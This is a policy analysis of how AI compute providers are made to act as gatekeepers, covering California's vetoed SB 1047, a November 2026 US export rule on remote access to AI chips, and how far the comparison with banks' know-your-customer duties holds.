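A year earlier, California had come close to requiring providers to prepare for cut-offs. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) was mainly about the developers of very large AI models, but one section covered anyone operating a "computing cluster". To qualify, a cluster needed a very fast internal network and a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. Reaching that capacity would take roughly 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic.

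The section's duties applied when a customer used enough computing to train a "covered model", which initially meant one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. The operator would have had to identify the customer, ask about its business purpose and means of payment, and assess whether it intended to train such a model. It would have had to repeat these checks if the customer came back for another run of that size, and keep its records for seven years. The applicant, whose whole order costs about $17 million, would have fallen well below the threshold.

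Operators would also have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of any resources used to train or operate models under the customer's control. Because the duty concerned the customer's resources, an operator could have complied by switching off all the customer's machines, without working out which models ran on them. Most providers could already do that, so the duty would mainly have made them prepare for it, such as by keeping track of every machine a large customer used.

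The bill would have required operators to have written procedures to ensure they had this capability, but it did not specify when they should use it or require them to consider who else a shutdown might harm. Developers, who had a similar duty, would have had to describe the conditions for a shutdown in a written safety protocol and consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. The omission for operators is strange because an operator knows less than the developer about who depends on a model.

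The digital-rights group EFF (2024) had also objected that the March 2024 version left unclear how officials could demand a customer's information or a shutdown, and it feared "troublesome government control over models". The final text let the Attorney General request records and seek injunctions against violations, but it still set out no procedure for ordering an operator to shut a customer down. Operators would have faced small penalties, at most $50,000 for a first violation, which is less than the applicant pays for seven hours of computing, and at most $10 million in total for related violations.

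Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) acknowledges that the bill covered "those providing the computing power" as well as developers, but he objected mainly to how it selected models. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that he thought a law aimed only at large, expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security". Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) quotes his complaint that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions.

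Newsom's criticism also applies to the shutdown duty, since a small model can do harm too. But a compute provider can count chips more easily than it can tell whether a customer's model makes critical decisions, which it usually can't see. A law that followed his preference would have to put most of its duties on developers and users. In 2025, Newsom signed a successor, SB 53. Economic Security Project describes it as setting transparency standards for AI systems and creating a public computing cluster. The law left out the duties on private cluster operators.

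## US export rules on remote access to AI chips

If the applicant's hidden owner is a Chinese company, the provider needs a US licence to serve it from Malaysia but not from Virginia. The difference comes from a November 2026 rule and a much older gap in the law.

### How renting escaped the controls on chips

US export controls traditionally apply when a commodity, software or technology is sent to another country or transferred within one. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that renting out computing involves neither, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted by WilmerHale).

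The advice mattered little for AI until October 2022, when BIS began requiring licences to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. A Chinese company that couldn't buy the chips could still pay a data centre in Singapore or Malaysia to run its jobs on them.

A year later BIS tightened the controls with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). From 17 November 2023, the rule required a licence for chips going to most other countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, so a Chinese firm could no longer have them delivered to its subsidiary in Singapore without one. But as the National Law Review points out, the rule did not expressly define "for an entity" to include selling that entity time on someone else's chips. BIS was aware of the problem, since it used the same rule to ask for public comments on customers who develop powerful AI models on rented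 infrastructure.

### Guidance, a licence condition and a bill

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS published guidance for exporters in its place.

The guidance left most rentals alone. It warned that a licence might be necessary if a company knew its chips would train models for a Chinese party's military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. It also added red flags for companies that ship chips. One was a buyer that had never imported advanced chips before October 2022, because the controls on China gave new middlemen a reason to appear. Another was a data centre that could not show it had the power, cooling or space for the servers it was ordering, which suggests the servers will go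 elsewhere. Exporters were also supposed to check a buyer's ownership and, according to the National Law Review, scrutinise data centres above 10 megawatts.

These signs mostly indicate smuggling. A well-built data centre with a long import record would have raised few of them, even if it ran mostly Chinese customers' jobs.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed US policy on chip sales to China by introducing case-by-case review of licence applications for chips of roughly the H200's class. One condition was that "know your customer" (KYC) procedures be in place to prevent unauthorised remote access. The condition makes sense because a licence names a particular buyer, but that buyer can rent out the chips' computing power to anyone. It also makes the US government depend on a company in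 China to keep out users such as a Chinese military laboratory, and few American officials could check whether it does.

Congress meanwhile considered closing the rental gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to chips as it controls their export. The House passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, as Li reported in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. It had not become law when WilmerHale wrote in November, and it will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027. BIS had supported the bill but then acted without waiting for it to pass.

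### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS announced the remote access rule on 15 November 2026, and the rule took effect when the Federal Register published it on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while BIS collects comments. The 60-day comment period ends on 18 January 2027, a public holiday, which is probably why some law firms give the deadline as 19 January.

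The announcement, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. An agency rarely credits its own regulation to someone else, and WilmerHale takes the phrase as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue it. ("Super intelligence" in the title just means AI. An executive order told agencies to change the term.)

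The central provision is a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. It requires a licence to export an advanced AI chip, re-export it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a foreign country, if the person doing so has "knowledge" that the chip is destined for a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate total processing performance (TPP) to or for restricted-country companies. A restricted-country company is one that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of 22 countries under US arms embargo, among them China, Russia and Iran. The same requirement applies to servers that contain the chips and to related software and technology.

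The data centre can be anywhere outside the United States, so the rule covers a German operator with a large Chinese customer just as it covers a Malaysian one. The usual licence exceptions are not available, and building the American chips into a foreign-made machine does not avoid the rule. In many other cases, US export rules ignore a small share of American parts in a foreign product, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this allowance does not apply here.

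Rentals that need a licence may still be allowed, because BIS will review applications case by case. It could, for instance, approve a Chinese carmaker's rental but refuse a defence contractor's. Nobody yet knows how strict BIS will be.

### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

TPP is a rating for a single chip, based on the manufacturer's figures. It multiplies the chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, this gives

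989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

In 8-bit arithmetic the chip performs twice as many operations per second, but each operation has half as many bits, so its TPP is again 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. A customer therefore can't change the chip's TPP by choosing another number format, which is an advantage over counting operations.

Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in a group. The number of H100s at the threshold is

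12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96,

so 757 chips stay below it and 758 exceed it. That is about 95 servers of eight chips each, which draw roughly one megawatt before cooling. The applicant's 4,000 chips add up to more than 63 million TPP.

The limit is a fixed amount of computing power, so it takes fewer chips to reach it if they are faster. The National Law Review estimates that 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or 223 of its B300s, are enough. Five full racks of B200s exceed the limit. They would fit in a large living room but need as much power as a small factory. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have set a higher limit, allowing each customer 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.

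What could a customer do with 758 H100s? At the 34% utilisation that Heim and colleagues assumed, each performs about 2.61 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, and together they perform

758 × 2.61 × 10²¹ ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

This threshold is a fiftieth of the 10²⁶ operations in President Biden's 2023 order, so BIS's restrictions cover far smaller customers than earlier proposals for KYC checks did.

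The threshold limits how much computing power a customer has at one time, not how long the customer keeps it, so it still allows substantial work. The Chinese company DeepSeek stated that training its V3 model, one of the strongest openly available models at the end of 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips and the same peak speed in this arithmetic. On 757 such chips, the same job would take a little over five months. V3 is well behind the best models of late 2026, and the figure leaves out failed experiments, but a developer willing to wait could still do a lot of training without a licence.

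It is also not entirely clear which customers' computing a data centre must add together. WilmerHale reads the threshold as covering the combined access of all restricted companies. On that reading, ten unrelated Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would put a data centre over the limit, although none could train a large model alone. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to computing provided to "a" restricted company, which suggests that each customer has its own allowance. A cautious operator will add up the computing of all restricted customers until BIS clarifies the point.

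Operators must also add up computing across "linked data centres", which are networked facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough. Without this provision, a provider could put 700 chips in each of five neighbouring buildings and sell access to all of them to the same customer. But a hyperscaler links its data centres in much the same way across continents, so the computing its Chinese customers use in Frankfurt, Tokyo and São Paulo may all count towards one total. Morrison Foerster suggests that such companies consider separating the computing that serves restricted customers from the rest.

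Nothing in the law firms' accounts suggests that anyone must add up what a customer rents from unconnected providers, so a Chinese developer could apparently rent 700 chips from each of three providers. Using all the chips for a single training run would be hard because they would need to exchange data constantly, but the developer could run separate experiments or serve users from all three providers.

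### Customers, their customers and their owners

The provision covers computing that a data centre supplies "to or for" a restricted company, directly or indirectly. The word "for" means that the restricted company need not be the one renting the chips. Suppose a Singaporean-owned firm in Singapore rents 2,000 chips in Johor and uses them to train a model under contract for a company in Hangzhou. The data centre needs a licence if it knows about the contract, even though the Hangzhou company never logs in. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the provision covers supplying models to restricted companies as well as training models for them.

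This is a sensible answer to the kind of intermediary Shenzhen University used to reach Amazon's chips, but its limits are unclear. The quoted wording seems broad enough to count the Singaporean firm as providing a model to restricted companies even if it trains the model for its own purposes and later sells access in China and forty other countries. A data centre can't easily know what its customer will sell next year.

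Data centres must also check who owns their customers. Under a note to the new section, their checks should establish whether any customer is under "direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. BIS explains that companies might otherwise escape the rule through restructurings or spin-offs. The banking rule covers only individuals who own at least 25% of a company. The quoted wording of the note sets no minimum stake, so a data centre would have to record even a Beijing venture fund's 2% stake in a customer.

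A 2% stake doesn't create a need for a licence, because that depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The checks are therefore broader than the prohibition. Providers may find this difficult to explain to customers, and some will probably decide that any Chinese shareholder is too much trouble. Jones Day's summary says the restriction covers entities "owned or controlled by" parties in the listed countries, which goes further than the official summary. Sales staff are likely to confuse the headquarters test with an ownership test too, since even lawyers who specialise in export controls can blur them.

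The rule has one exception based on the type of work. A data centre needs no licence if it provides computing only for a "commercial recommender system", which the rule defines as a tool "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. A Chinese-owned shopping or video app can therefore continue to use chips in Malaysia to recommend products or videos to its users. The exception does not cover any system that generates new content, and the exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS.

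The exception spares a large and fairly harmless business, but providers are bad at checking whether a customer meets its terms. A provider can see that chips are running a training job, but without the customer's code or data, it can't readily tell whether the model is being trained to rank videos or to write software. Because of the word "exclusively", a few weeks of training a model to write software would end the exception. BIS will have the exporter's report of what the customer claimed. A provider that wants to rely on the exception should insist on audit rights in the contract.

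### How a customer's silence becomes the seller's knowledge

Almost everything in section 744.24 depends on "knowledge", which has a wider meaning in export law than in ordinary speech. It includes certainty and awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them. A seller who is told that a customer is "basically a Shenzhen outfit" and asks no more questions has knowledge under this definition.

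Until now, under BIS's standing guidance, exporters were not to "self-blind" but could generally accept a customer's statements without checking them if there were no red flags. The remote access rule reverses this for chips bound for data centres. A seller that wants to show it lacked knowledge is expected to obtain information about how the data centre checks its own customers, and to be able to give it to BIS.

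According to the note that the National Law Review quotes, it is a red flag if the data centre refuses to answer or doesn't have the information. That red flag "presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'" unless the seller resolves it before proceeding. Until it does, the seller must treat the sale as though it knew that the chips would serve a restricted company in forbidden amounts. It can get a licence, get an answer, or drop the sale.

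The effect on the applicant is indirect but strong. Suppose a Malaysian provider has 4,000 H100s and wants 10,000 newer chips. The server maker asks how it screens its large customers. The provider reports that its largest customer is a Delaware company whose owner it can't identify. As far as the server maker can tell, that customer might have a Chinese parent, and it alone would exceed the threshold five times over. Because the server maker can't verify compliance, it is presumed to know of a violation and can't ship the 10,000 chips without a licence. The provider must then choose between a $17 million customer and the order its whole expansion depends on. It will probably give the applicant a week to produce the share register.

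This can happen without any official suspecting the applicant or anyone deciding that it did something wrong. A US bank with the same doubts could file a confidential report and keep the account open, but the export rule doesn't let a chip seller report the problem to BIS and ship the chips anyway.

The presumption covers a data centre that fails to answer its supplier but, in the wording the law firms quote, not a customer that fails to answer the data centre. If the Malaysian provider never intends to buy another chip, it can serve the applicant unless it is aware of a high probability that the owner is Chinese. An undisclosed owner in a secretive jurisdiction is probably not enough on its own to establish that awareness. But if the payments and most of the logins come from Shenzhen, the provider would be reckless to continue.

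Sellers that ship chips without a licence must also tell the recipient that a later switch to the restricted use will require one, and that the recipient must follow BIS's guidance on knowing its customers, according to the National Law Review. This notice makes it difficult for a data centre to claim later that it didn't know the rules.

Putting this work on sellers appeals to the government because a handful of companies make or assemble most of the world's AI servers, and BIS can fine them or cut them off far more easily than it can inspect a data centre in Thailand. Sellers also have influence over data centres that want their chips, especially while a data centre is growing, but this influence weakens once it has all the chips it needs.

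But a seller isn't well placed to judge the answers it gets. It sees only a description of the data centre's procedures and perhaps a list of customers, and it stands to make a lot of money if it accepts them. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that could indicate which country a chip is operating in. This helps against smuggling but does little about remote rentals, because a chip in Johor has the same location whether the person using it is in Kuala Lumpur or Shenzhen.

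BIS can settle doubtful cases by sending an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence to send specified items to a particular person or destination. The company then no longer has to weigh probabilities. The power to send these letters resembles the Treasury's power to name a foreign bank that American banks must avoid, except that BIS can send its letter privately and the customer may never see the reasons.

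### Data centres that already have the chips

A data centre might lawfully import chips for Malaysian customers, then sign up a Chinese customer a year later. BIS treats that change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", even though the chips do not move. The operator then needs the licence, whether or not it took part in the original import. WilmerHale says there is no exception for foreign data centres run by American companies, so Microsoft's customers in Johor face the same limit as any other operator's.

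Many data centres already had such customers on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave those providing a significant volume of computing to restricted companies until 17 February 2027, 90 days later, to obtain a licence if they wished to continue. BIS must grant the licence by then, so an operator that applies promptly could still miss the deadline if BIS is slow. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that the rule leaves open which arrangements qualify for the 90 days, and that existing contracts may not entitle a data centre to the information it now needs. For example, a contract signed in 2024 might promise a customer 2,000 chips until 2028 without requiring the customer to disclose its shareholders.

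The stated penalty for a data centre that misses the deadline is that it will "face future export restrictions", which is unusual. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify the existing prohibition that these licences would lift. One explanation is that the government is less sure of its power to punish a data centre for continuing a service than of its power to block chip exports to it. The threat may work just as well as punishment, since a cloud company that can't buy new chips will be obsolete in a few years.

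Under a separate restriction, exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whatever the chips are for, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The requirement doesn't apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the United Arab Emirates as a sixth country. The official summary doesn't, probably because the Emirates fall under an older group of licence requirements that the same rule restored.

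This second restriction may matter more than the first for a locally owned data centre in Malaysia. BIS can refuse a licence for the chips or attach conditions to it, such as checks on customers below 12 million TPP, without having to prove what any seller knew.

### Does BIS have the power to do this?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control exports, re-exports and transfers of items. WilmerHale argues that the rule appears to stretch this authority to a service that foreign companies provide to other foreign companies. The firm's best evidence is that BIS spent years advising that its regulations did not cover computing capacity, then supported the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress described as an expansion of the 2018 law. BIS would have had little reason to support an expansion if it already had the power.

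That argument is awkward for BIS, but an agency can reasonably ask for a clear statute even when it thinks an unclear one is sufficient. BIS has also drafted the rule so that it always concerns hardware. The rule requires a licence to send a chip to a certain kind of data centre, or to change what a chip already there is used for, but doesn't forbid anyone to rent out computing. US law has restricted goods according to their end use for decades. For example, a seller needs a licence to ship an otherwise permitted item if the seller knows it is for a nuclear weapon.

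Some parts of the rule are therefore probably more legally secure than others. Shipping 10,000 chips from one country to another is plainly an export or re-export, and BIS can very likely take account of who will use them. The claim that a chip undergoes a "transfer" when a new customer logs in to it is much harder to defend, because it conflicts with the 2009 advice, under which the customer receives no item. If a court struck out that part, the controls on future shipments could survive, which would keep most of the pressure on data centres that want to grow.

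A court may not decide the issue for some time. The 2018 law exempts most of what BIS does from the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal rules, so the issue may first come up as a defence when BIS tries to penalise someone. Congress could settle the issue at any time by passing the bill.

### Were earlier rentals already unlawful?

BIS also claims that some rentals have been illegal since 2023. It now interprets "for an entity" in the October 2023 rules as covering chips in a data centre where a restricted company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user, meaning it uses more than half of the total computing power. BIS says companies that broke this requirement "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure".

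This older test depends on the customer's share of a data centre's computing power, whereas the new threshold depends on the amount. If a small data centre with 400 H100s rents 250 of them to one Chinese company, that customer has about 4 million TPP, a third of the new threshold. But it uses 62.5% of the computing power, so on BIS's reading the chips needed a licence all along. A Chinese company that rents 10,000 of the 100,000 chips in a huge facility has 158 million TPP, which is far over the new threshold but was apparently allowed under the old test.

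BIS's reading is plausible. If someone builds a data centre in Malaysia solely to serve one company in Beijing, it is natural to say the chips in it are "for" that company. The controls on shipping chips to Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries would also have been nearly pointless if the same firms could use a whole data centre of chips bought by a cooperative owner.

BIS had given companies good reason to think otherwise. Its 2009 advice was still the best-known statement on the subject, and in 2023 it asked the public how to deal with rented infrastructure, which it would have had little reason to do if it had just restricted the main case. According to the National Law Review, when BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025, it also said it would not enforce the controls on AI models that might have curbed such services to China. The article treats the new claim as sleight of hand. Morrison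 Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier deployments "contestable". American courts generally don't let an agency punish people under a reading of a rule that they had no fair warning of, so a data centre that relied on the 2009 advice would have a strong defence.

The decision about self-disclosure is still difficult. Civil penalties can reach twice the value of a transaction, and an order for a few thousand AI chips costs well over $50 million. A company that comes forward usually gets a much lower penalty, but it would be admitting to something that may never have been an offence. A company that stays silent must hope that BIS doesn't find out or doesn't pursue the matter, and it still needs BIS's goodwill to get a licence by February.

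### Data centres inside the United States

The rule does not cover American data centres because section 744.24 applies only to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. The National Law Review points out that its note on customer checks also refers only to "the foreign data center".

The legal explanation is therefore simple, but the policy is hard to defend if the aim is to keep computing power away from Chinese developers. The preamble warns that rented chips could help to train models for cyber-espionage and weapons design, but chips in Virginia can train such models just as well. The same rule also removes the AI Diffusion Rule's control on exporting model weights, so a developer that trains a model in Virginia would not need a licence under that control to copy the weights to Shenzhen.

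American data centres are less worrying in some ways. Officials can subpoena their records and get court orders against them, and the police can visit. Smugglers would have to get the chips out of the country before taking them to China. Egan and Heim's case for letting Chinese developers keep renting is strongest for chips on American soil, but it depends on someone monitoring how the chips are used, and the Commerce Department has never put its 2024 proposal on customer identity into force.

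The Remote Access Security Act could also close this gap, because it covers a foreign person's access to a controlled chip over a network, wherever the chip is. The applicant might still escape, because it is a Delaware company and its provider would have to look to the holding company to find anyone foreign.

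## How far the comparison with banks holds

The scheme that Egan and Heim designed, the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal and the remote access rule all borrow from banking. Set out in steps, the argument for borrowing goes roughly like this:

1. Banks stand between wrongdoers and something they need, which is the ability to move money.
2. Banks can detect misuse at a bearable cost.
3. A bank's refusal really does get in a wrongdoer's way.
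4. It is therefore reasonable for the law to make banks check customers, report suspicions and sometimes refuse service.
5. Compute providers resemble banks in all these respects, so they should have similar duties.

Shortly before President Biden's order of October 2023, the technology newsletter Interconnected argued that cloud providers would be easier to regulate than banks. The US had more than 4,000 banks, 36 of them with over $100 billion in assets, but only a handful of cloud providers that mattered for AI. The largest providers also already meet the strict compliance requirements of their bank customers. But passing audits of how it stores a bank's data doesn't show that a company knows how to investigate a front company.

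Step 3 is also doubtful for banks, which have probably stopped only a small part of the money that criminals launder. Even if compute providers were exactly like banks, giving them similar duties might work no better than it has in banking.

### Kraakman's conditions

A more general test comes from legal theory. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold private parties liable because they could "disrupt misconduct" by refusing to cooperate with wrongdoers. He was thinking mainly of lawyers and accountants whose clients commit fraud.

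Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes the four conditions Kraakman set. First, the misconduct must be serious, and practicable penalties must be unable to deter it. Second, gatekeepers must lack adequate private incentives to stop it. Third, they must be able and willing to prevent it reliably, regardless of what wrongdoers want or what alternatives they could find in the market. Fourth, legal rules must be able to make gatekeepers detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

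Kraakman also considered the burdens on innocent third parties. But Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, objects that traditional gatekeeping theory, including Kraakman's, pays little attention to the rights of the people gatekeepers control. A duty could meet all four conditions and still be unfair to an honest applicant.

### Misconduct that penalties can't deter

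Penalties work badly against people who are out of reach or have nothing to lose. If a front for a firm in Shenzhen applies for 4,000 chips, the US can fine a Delaware shell company with no assets, but the owner can set up another next week. A foreign hacker is no easier to punish. With the most capable models, the harm might also far exceed what any developer could pay for afterwards. Export evasion, hacking and the use of stolen models therefore meet this condition fairly easily.

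Banks look for signs of money laundering, which Congress has defined as a crime. No general US law forbids a domestic company to train a powerful model, however alarming its plans, so a provider that refused such a customer would be enforcing a rule that no legislature has passed. The comparison with banks therefore doesn't apply to dangerous but lawful AI development until someone decides what customers may not do.

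### What a refusal costs the provider

Providers already have good reasons to refuse customers who attack other customers, use stolen cards or don't pay, because these customers harm the provider directly. Providers lose much less when a customer harms outsiders, unless the press finds out, as it did with Microsoft and Unit 8200. Private incentives are therefore inadequate in Kraakman's sense, and there is a case for a legal duty. Whether providers would obey it depends on how the penalties compare with the revenue from the customers they would have to refuse.

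Refusing a customer of the applicant's size costs a provider little. The order is worth about $17 million, but the provider would lose that much only if the chips stood idle for the full ninety days. In a market that grew by 55% in a year, it could probably find another customer within weeks. Two idle weeks would cost about $2.7 million. An export violation could bring a fine of twice the transaction's value and make it hard for the provider to buy more chips, so a sensible provider would turn the applicant away.

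The sums are very different for the largest customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion. A provider that received a fifth of that would earn $10 billion in a year from one customer. The maximum penalty in California's vetoed bill, $10 million, would have equalled less than nine hours of that revenue. Before its stock-market listing in 2025, CoreWeave disclosed that Microsoft had supplied 62% of its 2024 revenue. A company that depends so heavily on one customer can hardly cut it off and stay in business.

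Banks seldom depend so heavily on one customer, partly because US law generally bars a national bank from lending more than 15% of its capital to a single borrower. Heim and colleagues suggest that compute providers may eventually need prudential regulation too, to keep them sufficiently independent of their customers. A cap on revenue from any one customer would be an obvious way to do that, but it might have prevented CoreWeave from growing into a competitor to the hyperscalers.

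Badly designed liability can also discourage a provider from checking for misuse. Zittrain describes two early cases about defamatory messages online. In 1991, a court excused CompuServe because it believed, wrongly in Zittrain's view, that the company could not screen what users uploaded. In 1995, another court treated Prodigy as a publisher because it did screen its message boards. Congress overrode the Prodigy decision the following year. A compute provider that studies its customers' workloads could likewise gain knowledge that a court or BIS later holds against it. US export law reduces this problem by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Banking law also protects banks from liability for the reports they file, while compute providers have no protection as broad.

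### Payments and computing jobs

A payment has a sender, a receiver and an amount. If two banks are involved, both have a record, and an investigator can follow the money between them. The payment's purpose may be as unclear as that of a customer applying for compute, since a bill for "consulting" can cover almost anything. But money laundering consists largely of moving money, so a bank that traces where the money came from and where it went has understood much of the crime.

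Unlike a bank transfer, a computing job has no receiver. The provider sees busy chips and perhaps a large file leaving the cluster, and any harm happens months later, when someone uses the model somewhere else. Banks can also learn from decades of money laundering convictions, and FinCEN tells them which patterns to look for. Hardly anyone has been convicted of misusing a large training cluster, so nobody knows what the typical offender's usage looks like.

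Compute providers can afford to review their very large customers more thoroughly than banks can review ordinary account holders, because they have only a few such customers and each order is worth so much. If a thorough review cost $20,000 in staff time, that would be about 0.1% of a $20 million order. A bank could not spend that much on an ordinary account, which brings in far less revenue.

Providers can meet Kraakman's condition on detection if the law requires them to determine who a customer is and how much computing it uses, but not if it requires them to determine what the computing is for. Their records don't contain that information, so more analysts wouldn't help. Interconnected also argued that the customer's identity mattered most. It pointed out that regulators would want to know about a terrorist group's use of AI chips even if the job were tiny, and proposed that cloud providers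 constantly check their customers against the government's sanctions and export lists. Those checks would catch listed names but miss a new front company.

### What a refused customer does next

The condition most likely to fail is that gatekeepers must prevent misconduct whatever alternatives the market offers. If one provider turns an applicant away, the applicant's easiest alternative is another provider.

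TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports Synergy Research Group's estimate that the world cloud infrastructure market was worth $167.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon had 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) also lists Oracle and Alibaba with 4% each, SpaceX with 3%, and CoreWeave and Anthropic with 2% each. That leaves 24%, or about $40 billion a quarter, for other companies. Only around a third of the market is AI, so these shares are a rough guide to who could supply 4,000 AI chips. Even so, an applicant with $17 million to spend could approach many companies.

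Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than banking. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If all five refused an applicant, it would have to turn to the owners of the other 29%, some in China and many with no chips to spare. A refusal by one provider would mostly inconvenience a customer, but a rule that binds all the large ones could seriously delay it.

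The same concentration makes a wrongful refusal more damaging. Interconnected warned that regulation would strengthen the hyperscalers by making it harder for newcomers to compete, and noted that Microsoft and OpenAI had both promoted identity checks for cloud customers. A government that wants refusals to work has some reason to welcome a market with few providers, which is awkward if it also enforces competition law.

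A customer can also go abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, which held training data for about 300 servers their employer had rented there. That November, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the Chinese companies training models in Southeast Asian data centres. US controls on selling chips to China had moved some of the work abroad without stopping it. But the controls still hindered these companies, which wouldn't have gone to this trouble if they had equally good chips at home. The November 2026 rule is aimed at these arrangements and will work only if it covers most of the region's data centres.

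Buying chips would cost the applicant several times as much as renting them and would take much longer, because it would also need a building with several megawatts of power. The chip seller would ask questions too. A Chinese owner could use Chinese-made chips instead, though these have been scarce. The head of the US Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Output has probably grown since then. Every foreign refusal also gives Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei, an argument Egan and Heim made against a blanket ban on renting to China.

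Zittrain's history includes a case where gatekeeping failed almost completely. The US Supreme Court ruled against the file-sharing company Grokster in 2005, but the ruling had no practical effect on the spread of such software because newer networks had no central service to shut down. Gatekeeping suits compute better, because users could copy file-sharing software without limit, while a refused customer has to find someone else willing to rent or sell them 4,000 physical chips.

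### Developers with their own data centres

Some of the largest AI developers don't need a compute provider. Epoch AI estimates developers' computing capacity at the end of 2025 in "H100 equivalents", the number of H100 chips that would have the same total peak speed. The median estimates are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, about 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.62 million for SpaceX's. The uncertainty ranges are wide, especially for Google and Meta.

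OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 48% of the hardware these five developers use, and they own very little of that share. Most of the rest belongs to the developers' own parent companies, so no outsider can refuse to supply it. Requiring Google to vet itself would be like relying on a bank to report its own money laundering. Bank supervisors deal with that problem by inspecting the bank, and a government worried about these developers would also have to inspect them directly.

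The share that depends on outside providers could shrink. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in investing in their own computing, and that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's AI chips in 2026. Some developers have also become providers. SpaceX now rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, and Haranas (2026) reports in *Cloud Market Share Q3* that SpaceX and Anthropic have entered Synergy's list of the ten largest cloud infrastructure companies for the first time.

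Independent providers would still have a lot of computing to monitor. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing probably goes to users other than the leading laboratories, though the laboratories' share may grow considerably within a few years.

### Less computing for the same result

A refused customer can also make do with less computing power. It might train its model more slowly, train a smaller one, or adapt an openly available model, which needs far less computing than training from scratch.

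Better training methods make this easier every year. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If that continued for two years, the requirement would halve three times. A job that now needs 4,000 H100s for ninety days would then need

4,000 ÷ 2³ = 500 chips,

which is fewer than the 758 that trigger the export rule.

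Money differs from computing because laundering $10 million means moving $10 million, however skilled the launderer is. Inflation also helps the authorities. The $10,000 threshold above which US banks must report cash transactions dates from the 1970s, so it now catches much smaller transactions in real terms. A fixed limit on computing gets worse over time, because faster and cheaper chips push more ordinary customers over it, while better methods let developers reach a given dangerous capability without crossing it.

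The most advanced models may continue to need the largest clusters. If so, providers will remain well placed to notice who is building those models, but they will be much less able to stop someone from repeating the work a few years later with a modest order of computing power.

### Splitting work between providers

Structuring, the splitting of deposits to stay under a reporting limit, is a crime in the US even if the money is honest.

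A developer can do something similar by moving a partly trained model from one provider to the next. If it performs 4 × 10²⁵ operations with each of three providers, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶. That exceeds the threshold of 10²⁶ in President Biden's order, though each provider has seen only 40% of the threshold amount.

Using several cloud providers is legal, and honest developers often do it to get better prices or enough capacity. Banks also have help detecting customers who split their deposits, because they send their cash reports to FinCEN, which can add up deposits from different banks. No US agency collects comparable records of computing.

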